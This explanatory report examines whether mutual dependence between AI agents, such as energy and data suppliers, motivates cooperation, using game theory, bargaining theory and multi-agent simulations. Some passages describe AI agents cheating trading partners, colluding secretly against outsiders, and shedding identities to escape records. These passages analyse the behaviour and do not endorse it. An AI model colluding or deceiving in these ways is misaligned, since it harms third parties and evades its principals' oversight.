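# Mutual Dependence Among AI Agents as a Motive for Cooperation: Suppliers and Users of Energy and Data

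## What does it mean for AI agents to depend on one another?

AI agents are mutually dependent when each does worse without something that another supplies. For example, two agents in a data centre might each have to produce a forecast for a client, the first for a wind farm and the second for a shipping line. A forecast requires both wind readings and the computing to process them. The first agent controls electricity and processor time but has no records, while the second has ten years of wind readings but no processor time. Neither can produce its forecast alone, but both can if they trade.

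Mutual dependence is attractive because it might lead agents to cooperate without a rule requiring it. An agent that cannot manage without its partner has a reason to keep that partner supplied, even if nobody instructed it to be helpful. This idea is easy to test badly, because several other arrangements look much the same to an observer.

### Agents and simulated worlds

An agent is a program that observes its situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve the word for systems with a good deal of autonomy, and acknowledge that it is not always clear what qualifies. They use "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for. The wind farm's supplier and the shipping line's supplier would be two principals, each with its own agent.

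In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses the actions. A surrounding program describes the situation in words, and the model writes a reply that names an action, such as an offer of 50 units of power. The program then carries out the action, reports the result and prompts the model again. Other agents don't use language. They are trained by reinforcement learning, starting with more or less random actions and adjusting them according to a numerical reward.

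Most of the evidence on dependence comes from multi-agent simulations, small artificial worlds where several agents take turns acting under a researcher's rules while software logs every move. The researcher decides which agents can make what, and so can add or remove dependence and compare the results, which nobody can do in a real market. However, the simulations are less realistic. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, its call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes the lack of realistic and reproducible test environments as a bottleneck. It wants to fund worlds in which current models deal with one another over long periods, with proper tools and memory and under economic constraints.

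### Who needs whom

Theories of dependence among agents predate language models. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) adopts a definition by Castelfranchi and colleagues, in which one agent depends on another if the other can help it reach a goal or prevent it from doing so. In an example set in a research laboratory, a specialist in multi-agent systems can write a paper but cannot typeset it. Two colleagues can typeset, but they want nothing that the specialist can do. This dependence is one-sided and gives the colleagues power over the specialist.

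Two colleagues, one in telecommunications and the other in signal processing, each have to review an article in the other's field. Each can judge only articles in their own field, so they swap.

Sichman calls the swap "reciprocal" dependence, because the two goals differ, and keeps "mutual" dependence for agents that need each other for the same goal. In the theory, mutual dependence leads to cooperation and reciprocal dependence leads to exchange. An agent that shares its partner's goal hurts itself if it fails to do its part, whereas in a swap, the agent that is helped first can leave without returning the favour. Sichman therefore advises agents to prefer partners with the same goal.

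In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, Falcone and Sapienza use "mutual" for both cases, and this wider usage is more convenient. But the power agent and the data agent have different clients, so, like the two reviewers, either could take the other's help and give nothing back.

In Falcone and Sapienza's more exact definition, an agent depends on another for a task if the task requires actions, plans or resources that the other owns and that the agent either lacks or can use less well. The phrase "less well" allows for degrees of dependence. If the data agent could rent processor time from a second supplier for slightly more money, it would still depend on the power agent, but only to the extent of the price difference. An agent's outside option is what it gets if it does not deal with a given partner, and a good outside option weakens its dependence on that partner.

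An agent can also be wrong about its dependence on others. Falcone and Sapienza distinguish objective dependence, which holds whether or not anyone has noticed it, from subjective dependence, which is what an agent believes about its own needs. Only the belief can affect the agent's decisions. If a data agent has no record that its processor allowance runs out next week, it has no motive today to treat the power agent well. An experimenter who builds dependence into a world must therefore also check that the agents can find out about it.

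When agents depend on each other, each has power over the other. *Dependence in games and dependence games* expresses dependence in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It then uses dependence to define a class of games in which a coalition can force an outcome only if its members' dependencies are reciprocal.

### Four situations that look alike

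Experiments on "cooperation under scarcity" or "interdependent agents" use at least four different set-ups. A quick way to tell them apart is to remove an agent's partner and see how well the remaining agent does.

The opening case is an example of complementary production, in which each agent is a specialised producer of something the other needs and cannot make, or could make only with far more resources. Without the power agent, the data agent has no forecast to deliver. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) provides the clearest experimental version, a marketplace where each language-model agent can make only one of three goods and benefits only from consuming the other two.

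If both programs instead had their own readings and processors but ran off a single battery, they would share a common pool. The data agent would be better off without the power agent, because it would have more charge left to use. Agents in this position can affect and even ruin each other, but they have nothing to trade, and each needs only restraint from the other. Hammond and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2024, the GovSim benchmark, in which language-model agents fish from one lake and can empty it.

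Agents can share an objective without depending on one another. Suppose the two programs are each self-sufficient, and one owner instructs them to maximise the total number of forecasts they produce. If one is removed, the total falls, but the other can do its own work as well as before. "The same goal" is ambiguous here, because it could describe five agents that each maximise their own energy or five that all maximise their combined energy. Only the second group shares a single goal. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, ran a simulated economy with each kind of goal. When the goal is the combined total, an agent that gives energy away may simply be following its instructions, whether or not it needs anything in return.

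Agents that share an objective may also depend on one another, which makes it easy to mistake the shared objective for a motive that comes from dependence. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, discuss a software team made up of a planner agent, an executor agent and a reviewer agent. The executor depends on the planner because it can do little without a plan. But none of the three has interests apart from the team's, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the team as a whole is the smallest unit that acts independently. Since the planner has nothing to gain by withholding its plan, the fact that it shares the plan is not evidence that dependence motivated it.

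The remaining case is mere scarcity, where each program has its own meter and its own readings but too little power. Removing one program changes nothing for the other. Energy Society is mostly of this type. An agent spends energy on every token it generates (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gains energy by answering questions on its own. The exception is an agent that runs out of energy, which shuts down until another agent donates some. It depends completely on the donor, but the donor does not depend on it, just as the dependence was one-sided for the specialist who could not typeset.

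In the strict sense, agents are mutually dependent when each one's own success depends on what the other supplies, and only complementary production meets that condition. The other three can all produce helpful behaviour, but for different reasons, so a study of one of the four is weak evidence about another.

It would be handy to read the type of dependence off a log of what agents did. Two recent measures go some way. *Teams without teams* (2026) defines an interdependence share for a record of collaboration:

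interdependence share = (actions that build on another actor's contribution) ÷ (all actions)

If the two forecasting agents take 20 actions and 8 of them build on something the other made, the share is 0.4. A second number, reciprocity, is the fraction of linked pairs in which each agent has built on the other's work at least once. A pair counts as fully reciprocal even if one agent used the other's output ninety times and the other used the first's only once.

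*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) adds the condition that the help be useful. It defines an interdependence as a pair of actions involving the same object, one by a "giver" and a later one by a "receiver". The interdependence is constructive only if the object ends up in a state that the goal requires and the agents aren't simply repeating a loop, such as passing an onion back and forth.

Both measures record who used whose work, but neither can show that the user needed that work. An agent needs a partner's work only if it has no alternative. The data agent might have run all its forecasts on the power agent's processors out of habit, even though an equally good machine was idle. To test for need, someone has to remove the partner, or know the rules of the world well enough to work out what would happen without it.

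### Energy and data as goods

"Energy" is whatever an agent must use up to keep acting. In simulations, it may be food in a grid world or a token budget. In deployed systems, it is electricity, cloud credit or a spending limit on model calls. "Data" is information that another agent needs to act well. In simulations, it may be half the clues to a puzzle or the location of a resource. In deployed systems, it may be sensor readings, customer records or access to a licensed database. Payment protocols already let software buy either with a small payment for each request, but the number of payments is a poor measure of real trade because an operator can pay itself.

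Energy and data differ in ways that affect any bargain over them. When the power agent hands over a unit of energy, it no longer has that unit, and the recipient will need more once it has used the energy up. Energy is also easy to measure. If the data agent was due 50 units and got 30, it can see the shortfall on a meter.

Data is not used up when it is shared. After the data agent sends its wind readings to the power agent, it can sell the same readings to the power agent's competitors, and the power agent can keep its copy. If the readings do not go out of date, the power agent may never need another delivery, in which case it no longer depends on the data agent, while the data agent still needs power. With a live feed, the power agent keeps needing new deliveries because old readings lose their value.

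Data is also hard to check. A buyer can hardly judge a set of readings without seeing it, but once the buyer has seen it, they have little reason to pay. Even then, false readings may look just like true ones until a forecast based on them goes wrong. Falcone and Sapienza's simulated world has a mild form of this problem. Its agents may lack blocks or plans for stacking them. All agents know who owns each block. They also know which plans the others hold, but not what those plans contain.

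So the two suppliers have different opportunities to cheat. If the power agent delivers too little, the shortfall will be obvious, whereas the data agent can deliver worthless data that looks complete.

### Defection, cooperation and collusion

An agent defects when it takes the benefit of an exchange without delivering its own side. For example, the power agent defects if it accepts the wind readings and then keeps its processors for itself. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that could book a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one. This suits its user no matter what other assistants do, but if every assistant does it, nobody can find a table.

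Trade in energy fits the pattern slightly better than trade in data. Delivering energy always leaves the supplier with less, so it always gains something by holding back. Sending a copy of existing data uses almost no resources, but the data agent may be tempted to skip the work of keeping the readings accurate, or to withhold them to keep the advantage of being the only one who has them.

Cooperation is joint action that leaves the participating agents better off than if they had acted separately. The honest swap that allowed both forecasts to be delivered on time is an example. Agents can fail to cooperate even when they share a goal, as when two cars both try to make way for an ambulance but follow different conventions about which side to pull over to. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and reserve the word "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ. Agents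 that trade energy for data on behalf of separate clients have goals that partly overlap, so they can come into conflict in this sense.

The definition of cooperation does not mention anyone outside the group. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms those outside it or breaks the rules they were set. If the power agent and the data agent agree to refuse service to a cheaper forecaster so that both their clients keep paying high prices, they are still cooperating with each other. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion usually involves secrecy, and that an AI system may collude without its developer intending it, because the system has learned that colluding benefits it.

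### Agents with different owners

When one company owns both agents, their dependence on each other is an engineering problem, because the company can order the power agent to share and rewrite it if it doesn't. When the agents have different owners, nobody has that authority over both, so their reasons to deal honestly must come from contracts, oversight or their own interest in continuing to deal with each other.

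Agents of different principals now deal with each other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, with no human intervention once trading began. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the actual goods afterwards. In parallel runs that mixed two models, the stronger model got better prices for its users, and users with the weaker model mostly did not notice.

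The technology for such dealings between companies is being developed but is far from universal. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, hand over tasks and return results. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counted only 5 users of the protocol among 22 AI firms. The project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft have also formed a consortium to make agents interoperable, according to iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable*.

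None of this is mutual dependence yet. A standard for handing over tasks makes it easier to rely on a stranger's agent, but just as easy to switch to another one. In Project Deal, no one needed a particular trading partner, and a seller who couldn't find a buyer for a snowboard simply kept it. An agent that runs out of processor time halfway through a job is in a much weaker position, and how well it fares depends on what its supplier stands to lose.

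## When does needing each other make cooperation pay?

An agent that needs its partner still has a reason to cheat if it saves more by cheating than it would lose without the partner. A small model makes this comparison exact. An energy agent supplies processor time and a data agent supplies wind readings. (The forecasting example called the energy agent the power agent, but "power" has a second meaning in this theory.) Each agent gives up 1 to make a unit that is worth 3 to the other and nothing to itself.

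### A single exchange

If both agents deliver, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. If only one delivers, it loses 1 and its partner gains 3. If neither delivers, both get 0. In the table, the energy agent's payoff comes first.

| | Data agent delivers | Data agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy agent delivers** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Energy agent withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

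If the data agent delivers, the energy agent gets 2 by delivering and 3 by withholding. If the data agent withholds, the energy agent gets −1 by delivering and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases, because making the unit lowers the agent's payoff by 1. The data agent faces the same choice, so two self-interested agents both withhold and get 0 each, when each could have had 2 if both had delivered.

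This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. Game theorists label its payoffs T for temptation (3), R for reward (2), P for punishment (0) and S for the sucker's payoff (−1). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same structure.

In a single exchange, greater dependence raises the value of cooperation but gives neither agent a reason to cooperate. If each unit were worth 300 instead of 3, mutual delivery would give each agent 299, but each would still be better off by 1 if it withheld its own unit.

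### Repeated exchange

That changes if the agents expect to meet again. Suppose each agent delivers until its partner cheats, and then never deals with that partner again. Cheating then gains an agent 1 in the current round but loses it 2 in every later round.

The comparison depends on the weight that the agent puts on the next round, written δ, a number between 0 and 1. It combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much the agent cares about later payoffs. An agent that cares about the future as much as the present, but sees only a 50% chance of another round, has a δ of 0.5. The round after that counts for δ², and so on. The two totals are:

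always deliver: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

cheat now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Delivering is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3

This condition is fairly easy to meet. If both agents value future rounds as much as the present one, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough, and dealings with that chance of continuing last only 1.5 rounds on average. Unlike in a single exchange, how much the agents need each other also matters. If each unit were worth 300, the threshold would fall to 1/300.

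The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this argument famous through computer tournaments. Axelrod (1992) writes in *Citation Classic Commentary* that cooperation based on reciprocity can be stable among egoists if the "shadow of the future" is long enough. This condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two agents each expect the other to cheat, neither has a reason to deliver, even when δ is 0.99, because an agent that delivers alone loses 1.

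The threshold also depends on how well an agent does after trade breaks down. Suppose each agent has an outside option worth 1 per round, perhaps because it can buy from a more expensive supplier. P then rises from 0 to 1, and the threshold becomes 1/(3 − 1), or 1/2. If the outside option were worth 2, the threshold would be 1, and no agent that discounted the future at all would stay honest.

Going without a partner's supply may also harm an agent. A data agent without power might lose part of its archive, and an energy agent without readings might lose clients. If each loss lowers the agent's payoff by 2 per round, P is −2 and the threshold falls to 1/(3 + 2), or 1/5. T stays at 3, because an agent that cheats still receives its partner's unit in that round.

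Charging agents for each token, as Hansen and colleagues did in The Energy Society, does not by itself give them a reason to cooperate. Suppose each agent loses 1 per round just to keep running, whatever else happens. The payoffs T, R and P drop to 2, 1 and −1, but the threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), which is still 1/3. Only differences between payoffs enter the formula, so a loss that is the same in every outcome cancels out.

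The exception is when an agent shuts down permanently if it runs out of what its partner supplies. Suppose the data agent cannot run without its partner's energy, and that while running it also does unrelated work worth 2 per round after upkeep. It then gets 4 per round if it delivers, or 5 once if it cheats, after which it shuts down and gets nothing. Its threshold is (5 − 4)/(5 − 0), or 1/5.

But the risk of shutdown can also discourage cooperation. An agent with an 80% chance of shutting down before the next round, whatever it does, has a δ of at most 0.2. With the original payoffs, its best choice is to cheat. So an agent close to shutdown may depend most on others and also be the most likely to cheat them.

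### Do language-model agents respond to these incentives?

The threshold describes an agent that maximises its own payoff and looks ahead. Language-model agents often behave differently.

Changing the chance of another round has had inconsistent effects. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, changing this chance made little difference to how much models cooperated under plain repetition. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which the chance that a match would end after each round was 10%, 25% or, in a stress test, 75%. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as this chance rose. After a round in which its partner had exploited it, it went back to cooperating 3.4% of the time at the 10% setting and 1.7% at the 25% setting, and in the stress test it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving and always cooperated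 in the stress test, although a 75% chance of ending leaves a δ of at most 0.25.

Models may also react to changes that should make no difference. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models at ten payoff scales and found that the scale affected how often they cooperated.

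A larger threatened loss may not affect how much agents cooperate, though it ought to, as in the case with 2 units of damage. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which agents contribute to a shared target and risk losing what they kept if the group falls short. For four of the models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the size of the risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%.

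None of these games has complementary production. The agents score points from a table or contribute to a common fund, whereas each of the 18 traders in Ng and Shen's marketplace makes a good that others need. Still, the results make it harder to infer behaviour from payoffs. A designer can lower the threshold to 1/5 and find that this has no effect on a particular model. A model that cooperates above the threshold may also do so for some other reason, since OpenAI's model cooperated most when the future counted for least.

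### Punishing a partner that one needs

Even for agents that do calculate, the argument works only if an agent will really cut off a partner that cheats, and this becomes less plausible as dependence grows. If the data agent cheats and the energy agent carries out its threat, the energy agent gives up 2 in every later round, or 4 if going without also does 2 units of damage. The same damage that lowered the threshold from 1/3 to 1/5 therefore doubles what the energy agent loses by punishing.

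A data agent that expects its partner to resume trade after being cheated has little to fear from a threat to stop. It can cheat and collect 3 instead of 2. The threat is rational in itself, because once neither agent expects a delivery, neither gains by delivering alone. But both would gain by agreeing to start again, and language-model agents can discuss such an agreement.

Some evidence suggests that such agents are poor at refusing bad terms. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) studied a "hold-up" game, in which a seller spends money adapting a product for one buyer, who can then offer very little for it. In the games where agents gave written reasons, sellers run by Anthropic's Opus model rejected only 5 of 638 offers of zero, and none of 28 when the buyer held a renegotiable option to purchase. These were one-off deals, so the sellers had no future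 trade to protect by refusing. Even so, a buyer who knew this pattern would have no reason to offer more.

One remedy is for the energy agent to demand one free delivery from the data agent as compensation before normal trade resumes. The energy agent gets 3 in that round instead of the usual 2, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The data agent loses 1 in that round but then gets 2 per round again, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as before.

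The other remedy is a choice of partners. If the energy agent can switch to another data agent on the same terms, it loses nothing by cutting off one that cheats, so its threat to do so becomes believable.

But the cheat may be able to switch too. If it can find a new energy agent by the next round, it loses nothing by cheating, and the threshold rises to 1. Being able to choose partners therefore supports cooperation only if a cheat has more trouble replacing its partner than an honest agent does. Even a small difference can be enough. If a cheat must go one round without a partner, it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so honesty is the better choice when δ is at least 1/2. If future partners can see its record and none will deal with it again, the threshold returns to 1/3.

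Seeing a partner's history affects how language models treat it, though not always in ways that help cooperation. When agents in *CoopEval* could see a partner's history, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against one that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. If that pattern held in a real market, an agent that had cheated could get better treatment by discarding its identity and returning as a newcomer.

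### Comparative advantage

So far, each agent in the model makes one good by assumption. The economist David Ricardo gave the classic explanation of why anyone would specialise, which applies even when each side can make both goods. In *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo (1817) supposes that a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal. A quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal, so Portugal needs less labour for both goods.

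Without trade, England needs 220 men to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine, and they swap one for one, England needs only 200 men and Portugal only 160. Portugal gains by buying cloth from a less efficient producer because its own workers are more useful making wine. Each country has a comparative advantage in the good it makes, meaning that it gives up less of the other good to make it than its partner would. According to John Stuart Mill's essay *Of the Laws of Interchange Between Nations*, even the best writers before Ricardo thought the point of foreign trade was to get rid of surplus produce.

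By the same reasoning, an energy agent that is faster than its partner at both running processors and cleaning data may still do best to buy clean data if its time is worth more on other work.

However, this kind of dependence is a matter of degree. Suppose the data agent could generate its own unit of energy at a cost of 2. Since the unit is worth 3, the agent's outside option is 1, and its threshold is 1/2. More generally, if making its own energy costs k, for k between 1 and 3, its threshold is 1/k. As the agent gets better at supplying itself, k falls towards 1 and the threshold rises towards 1. Ricardo described the extreme case, in which England discovers a better way of making wine and the exchange of cloth for wine stops, although nothing has changed in Portugal.

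Agents may have good reasons to learn to supply themselves. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, favour specialised AI systems but review the economic case for vertical integration, where a firm owns its whole supply chain. Firms integrate when they have poor information about suppliers, when dealing with them is costly, or when contracts are hard to specify. Data buyers commonly face all three problems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that a system seeking autonomy and resilience may do better if it is general.

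Ricardo's argument also assumes that capital and labour do not move freely between countries, an assumption that looks shakier for software than it did for nations. He thought that if they could move freely, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, but that people were reluctant to leave home and to trust their money to a foreign government. Software is not tied to a place in this way, and if an owner can copy the more efficient agent onto more machines, there may be no reason to keep the less efficient one. Specialisation then lasts only where something is hard to copy, such as a power connection or exclusive access to a sensor.

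Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, are more optimistic about specialisation. They built a mathematical model of agents with different skills, meant to apply to economies, ecosystems and computing, and found that systems optimised for performance become increasingly diverse, up to a limit set by the demands on them. But in their model, an optimisation procedure chooses the agents' skills and connections to meet a given demand. The result therefore supports the claim that specialised agents can produce more together, but leaves open whether agents with separate interests would do so.

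### Power as the reverse of dependence

Once one agent has an alternative and the other does not, they no longer need each other equally. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the standard account of such imbalances, the sociologist Richard Emerson says that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B can provide and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, and calling someone powerful makes no sense without specifying over whom.

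Suppose the energy agent has an outside option worth 1 and the data agent has none. A simple measure of dependence is what each would lose per round without the other, which is 1 for the energy agent and 2 for the data agent. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power the "power advantage", which here is 1 in favour of the energy agent. He defines the "cohesion" of a relationship as the average dependence, here 1.5. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to empirical research, so these figures only illustrate the idea. Cohesion can be low or high even when two agents depend on each other equally.

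Emerson thought that unbalanced relationships are unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then tries to reduce it. He listed four ways to restore the balance, all of which have counterparts here:

- The data agent can want less, by running fewer forecasts.
- It can find another source of energy.
- It can make the energy agent want more from it, for instance by replacing a fixed archive with a live feed.
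- It can join with other data agents and bargain as one, which leaves the energy agent with no alternative. Emerson's example is organised labour, though cartels work in the same way.

An agent's alternatives depend on the whole network. *A theory on power in networks* (2015) applies Emerson's idea to Europe's gas pipelines. A country is powerful if the countries connected to it have few others to trade with, so it can be powerful without being at the centre of the map. The analysis assumes that gas sold to one country is not available to another. The same is true of processor time, so an energy agent's customers compete for its supply. Wind readings, however, can be supplied to one agent and still be available to others.

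Dependence can also grow over time. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) uses Emerson's theory to argue that people become more dependent on an AI assistant as it accumulates a history they cannot take elsewhere. The same argument would apply to a data agent that stored its archive on its supplier's machines and could not export it, because its outside option would get worse as the archive grew.

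### Dividing the gain

Emerson's theory indicates who has the advantage but not how much it is worth. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate this in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Under the conditions he set out, two bargainers settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without cooperating.

He derived this rule from a few requirements. The bargainers do not settle for one outcome if another is better for both. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. And removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice.

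The energy and data agents have 4 to divide in each round, 2 from each delivery. Without a deal, the energy agent gets 1 and the data agent gets 0. If the energy agent's share is x, the product of their gains is:

(x − 1) × (4 − x)

The two gains always add up to 3, so their product is largest when each agent gains 1.5. The energy agent then ends up with 2.5 and the data agent with 1.5. They could arrange this by both delivering as before, with the data agent paying the energy agent an extra 0.5 per round.

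Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The last assumption is doubtful when one of the goods is data that the buyer cannot judge before buying it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language-model agents bargaining with partial information, therefore uses Nash's solution as a baseline rather than a forecast.

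Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) raised a more specific objection in *An outside option experiment*, arguing that economists had often been naive to plug outside options into Nash's formula. When they analysed bargaining as a sequence of strategic moves, an outside option affected the deal only if the bargainer would really leave to take it. Their experiment supported this prediction. With an equal split, the energy agent gets 2, so it would not leave for 1, and the split should stay at 2 and 2. If its outside option were 2.5, a threat to leave would be real, and the data agent would have to give it 2.5.

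The right answer for the energy agent depends on when it receives the 1. If it can sell its processor time elsewhere during negotiations, delay hurts it less than it hurts the data agent, so a split of 2.5 and 1.5 is a reasonable estimate. If it gets the 1 only by leaving for good, the equal split is more plausible.

In a market, outside options come from other possible partners, who have outside options of their own. In *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, Rong and Tang (2026) find two partners' outside options by removing the link between them and working out what each could get in the market that remains. Suppose two identical energy agents compete for one data agent that will deal with only one of them. Whichever energy agent is left out gets nothing, so both keep offering better terms until the data agent keeps almost all of the 4.

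These theories also assume that the agents find a deal that benefits both. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. One representative proposed a plan for a vote, and a single veto sent every group back to its fallback payoff. Two of the four plans would have benefited every group, so a random choice would have been one of them half the time, but the model proposed one in only 6 of 60 games. When it could see how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. Representatives vetoed all 83 offers that would have lost their group points, so the fallback protected them from bad deals but didn't help them find good ones.

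Even when agents agree on a split, the terms affect who is tempted to cheat. With an equal division, the data agent needs a δ of at least 1/3 to stay honest, and the energy agent, which has the outside option, needs at least 1/2. If the energy agent uses its advantage to get the extra 0.5, the data agent has more reason to cheat. It now saves 1.5 by withholding both its readings and its payment, so its threshold rises to 1/2. The energy agent's threshold falls to 2/5 because it has more to lose.

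## How are agents made to need one another, and do trained agents learn to trade?

No published simulation appears to put some agents in charge of energy and others in charge of data. The evidence for this proposed pairing comes from separate experiments in which agents trade other goods, run short of energy or hold different pieces of information.

The builder of such a world must decide who can make what, what each agent needs, how much it consumes to keep running, how long goods last, who can reach whom, and how goods change hands. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes a detailed test of most of these choices. The team built a simulated world called Fruit Market at DeepMind and changed its rules one at a time to find out when trade appeared.

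### Apple farmers and banana farmers

Fruit Market is a grid of apple trees and banana trees. Ten agents, five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers, walk around it for 1,000 steps at a time. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe apple tree picks two apples in a single step. At a banana tree it has only a 5% chance of picking anything per step, so it needs 20 steps on average to pick two bananas. But it gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes.

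To trade, an agent posts an offer such as "2 apples for 1 banana", with at most three of each fruit. If another agent within four tiles has posted a compatible offer, the software swaps the fruit. Both sides do better at any allowed exchange rate than by eating what they grow. Even at the worst rate for it, an Apple Farmer gives up three apples worth 3 in total for a banana worth 8. Production is complementary, but only mildly, because each farmer can slowly grow its own favourite fruit.

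The agents started with no knowledge of this. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that an agent has already tried, so an agent can learn to trade only after it has traded by accident. Each of the 16 agents had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience, over roughly 800,000 episodes.

The farmers learned to trade. They came to grow mostly the fruit they were good at growing and to eat almost only the other kind. When the two trees were equally common, the exchange rate settled at one apple per banana. When apple trees were twice as common, it settled at three apples for two bananas, although no rule required apples to lose value.

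The extra apples mainly helped the Banana Farmers. They earned just under 2,000 per episode from eating apples, while the Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000 from eating bananas. Emerson's theory would predict this, since a supplier has less power over its customers when its good is easy to find elsewhere.

How much an agent wanted a good mattered less. Johanson and colleagues raised the Banana Farmers' reward for eating apples to as much as five times its usual value, expecting these agents to outbid one another, but neither the price of apples nor the number grown changed. So a designer can make one agent need another's product much more without changing how much it gives in exchange.

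### Specialties, needs and upkeep

A specialty creates dependence only if the specialist also needs something else. An energy agent that needs only energy has no reason to trade. If it also needs data, it is worse off without a partner, which lowers the threshold for honesty in the model of repeated exchange.

Fixed roles push agents towards trade by making self-sufficiency inefficient. Johanson and colleagues considered an alternative in which all agents have the same abilities but apples and bananas grow in different places, so that agents could specialise by location. They found that agents learn to collect everything for themselves much more easily than they jointly learn to over-produce one fruit and swap it.

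Upkeep is a need that an agent must keep meeting, which in Fruit Market is hunger. An agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point of reward on every step until it eats. It can eat any fruit, including its own, so hunger does not make it need a partner. Yet virtually all trade disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty, even though trained agents had almost entirely avoided it.

They found two reasons. Without the threat of hunger, agents ate fruit as soon as they picked it and carried less than one piece of each kind on average, so they had nothing to offer when they met. Apple Farmers also spent much of their time picking bananas for themselves, which they did slowly, so they had few apples to sell. Hunger had encouraged agents to pick the fruit they could gather quickly and keep some in reserve, and once they carried spare fruit, they could discover trade by chance.

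In a third version, the researchers left hunger out but also cut the 5% chance to zero, so that an Apple Farmer could get bananas only from a Banana Farmer. Trade returned, slightly later than in the standard world. This is the closest Fruit Market comes to a direct test of dependence, and it is encouraging that complete dependence led agents to trade without hunger when partial dependence had not.

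But the theory of incentives doesn't explain how it did so. The agents already had good reason to trade in the version with the 5% chance, because trade yielded far more than slow self-supply. They failed to trade because they discovered self-supply first and stopped looking for alternatives.

Language-model agents have been trained on text about markets, so they are less likely to need this kind of hint. For them, upkeep mainly sets a deadline for getting more resources. In The Energy Society, for example, Hansen and colleagues set the energy used per token according to the model's size, so an agent's model partly determines how soon it must find more energy.

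### Storage and distance

Spoilage makes goods harder to hoard. A data agent with ten rounds of stored energy could cheat its supplier and then spend ten rounds looking for another one. If unused energy vanished at the end of each round, the data agent would need a delivery every round, so breaking with its supplier would hurt it immediately. However, spoilage also weakens sellers, who can hardly hold out for a better price when their goods will be worthless in the next round.

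Fruit Market doesn't test this, since its agents can carry fruit from one step to the next without losing any. Some forms of energy can be stored, such as prepaid token credit, which may last for months, but unused processor time is lost. Data similarly comes in both archives and live feeds.

Limits on who can meet whom have mixed effects too. An agent with few partners within reach has poor alternatives to its current one and will probably meet the same partners again, both of which favour honesty. But it may fail to find a partner at all.

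The fruit farmers learned to trade whether they had to stand next to each other or could be up to 20 tiles apart. They learned more slowly at the shortest distance, and they earned more at longer distances because they spent less time walking.

The penalty for walking was a bigger obstacle. When it was 1 per tile instead of the usual 0.25, agents grew apples to eat themselves and sold hardly any. Trade recovered at the same penalty once Johanson and colleagues placed a marketplace in the middle of the map, a fixed trader that always had fruit and offered the same price. They concluded that the agents had struggled because their partners were moving around and still learning. A reliable first customer may therefore help dependent agents start trading.

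The marketplace also served as an outside option for both groups. When it stood among the trees and gave three bananas for an apple, agents traded with one another at that rate too. This effect weakened as the researchers moved the marketplace further into barren land, and at the most remote spot nearly all trade went back to about one for one. This fits the finding of Binmore and colleagues that an alternative affects a bargain only if someone would actually leave to take it.

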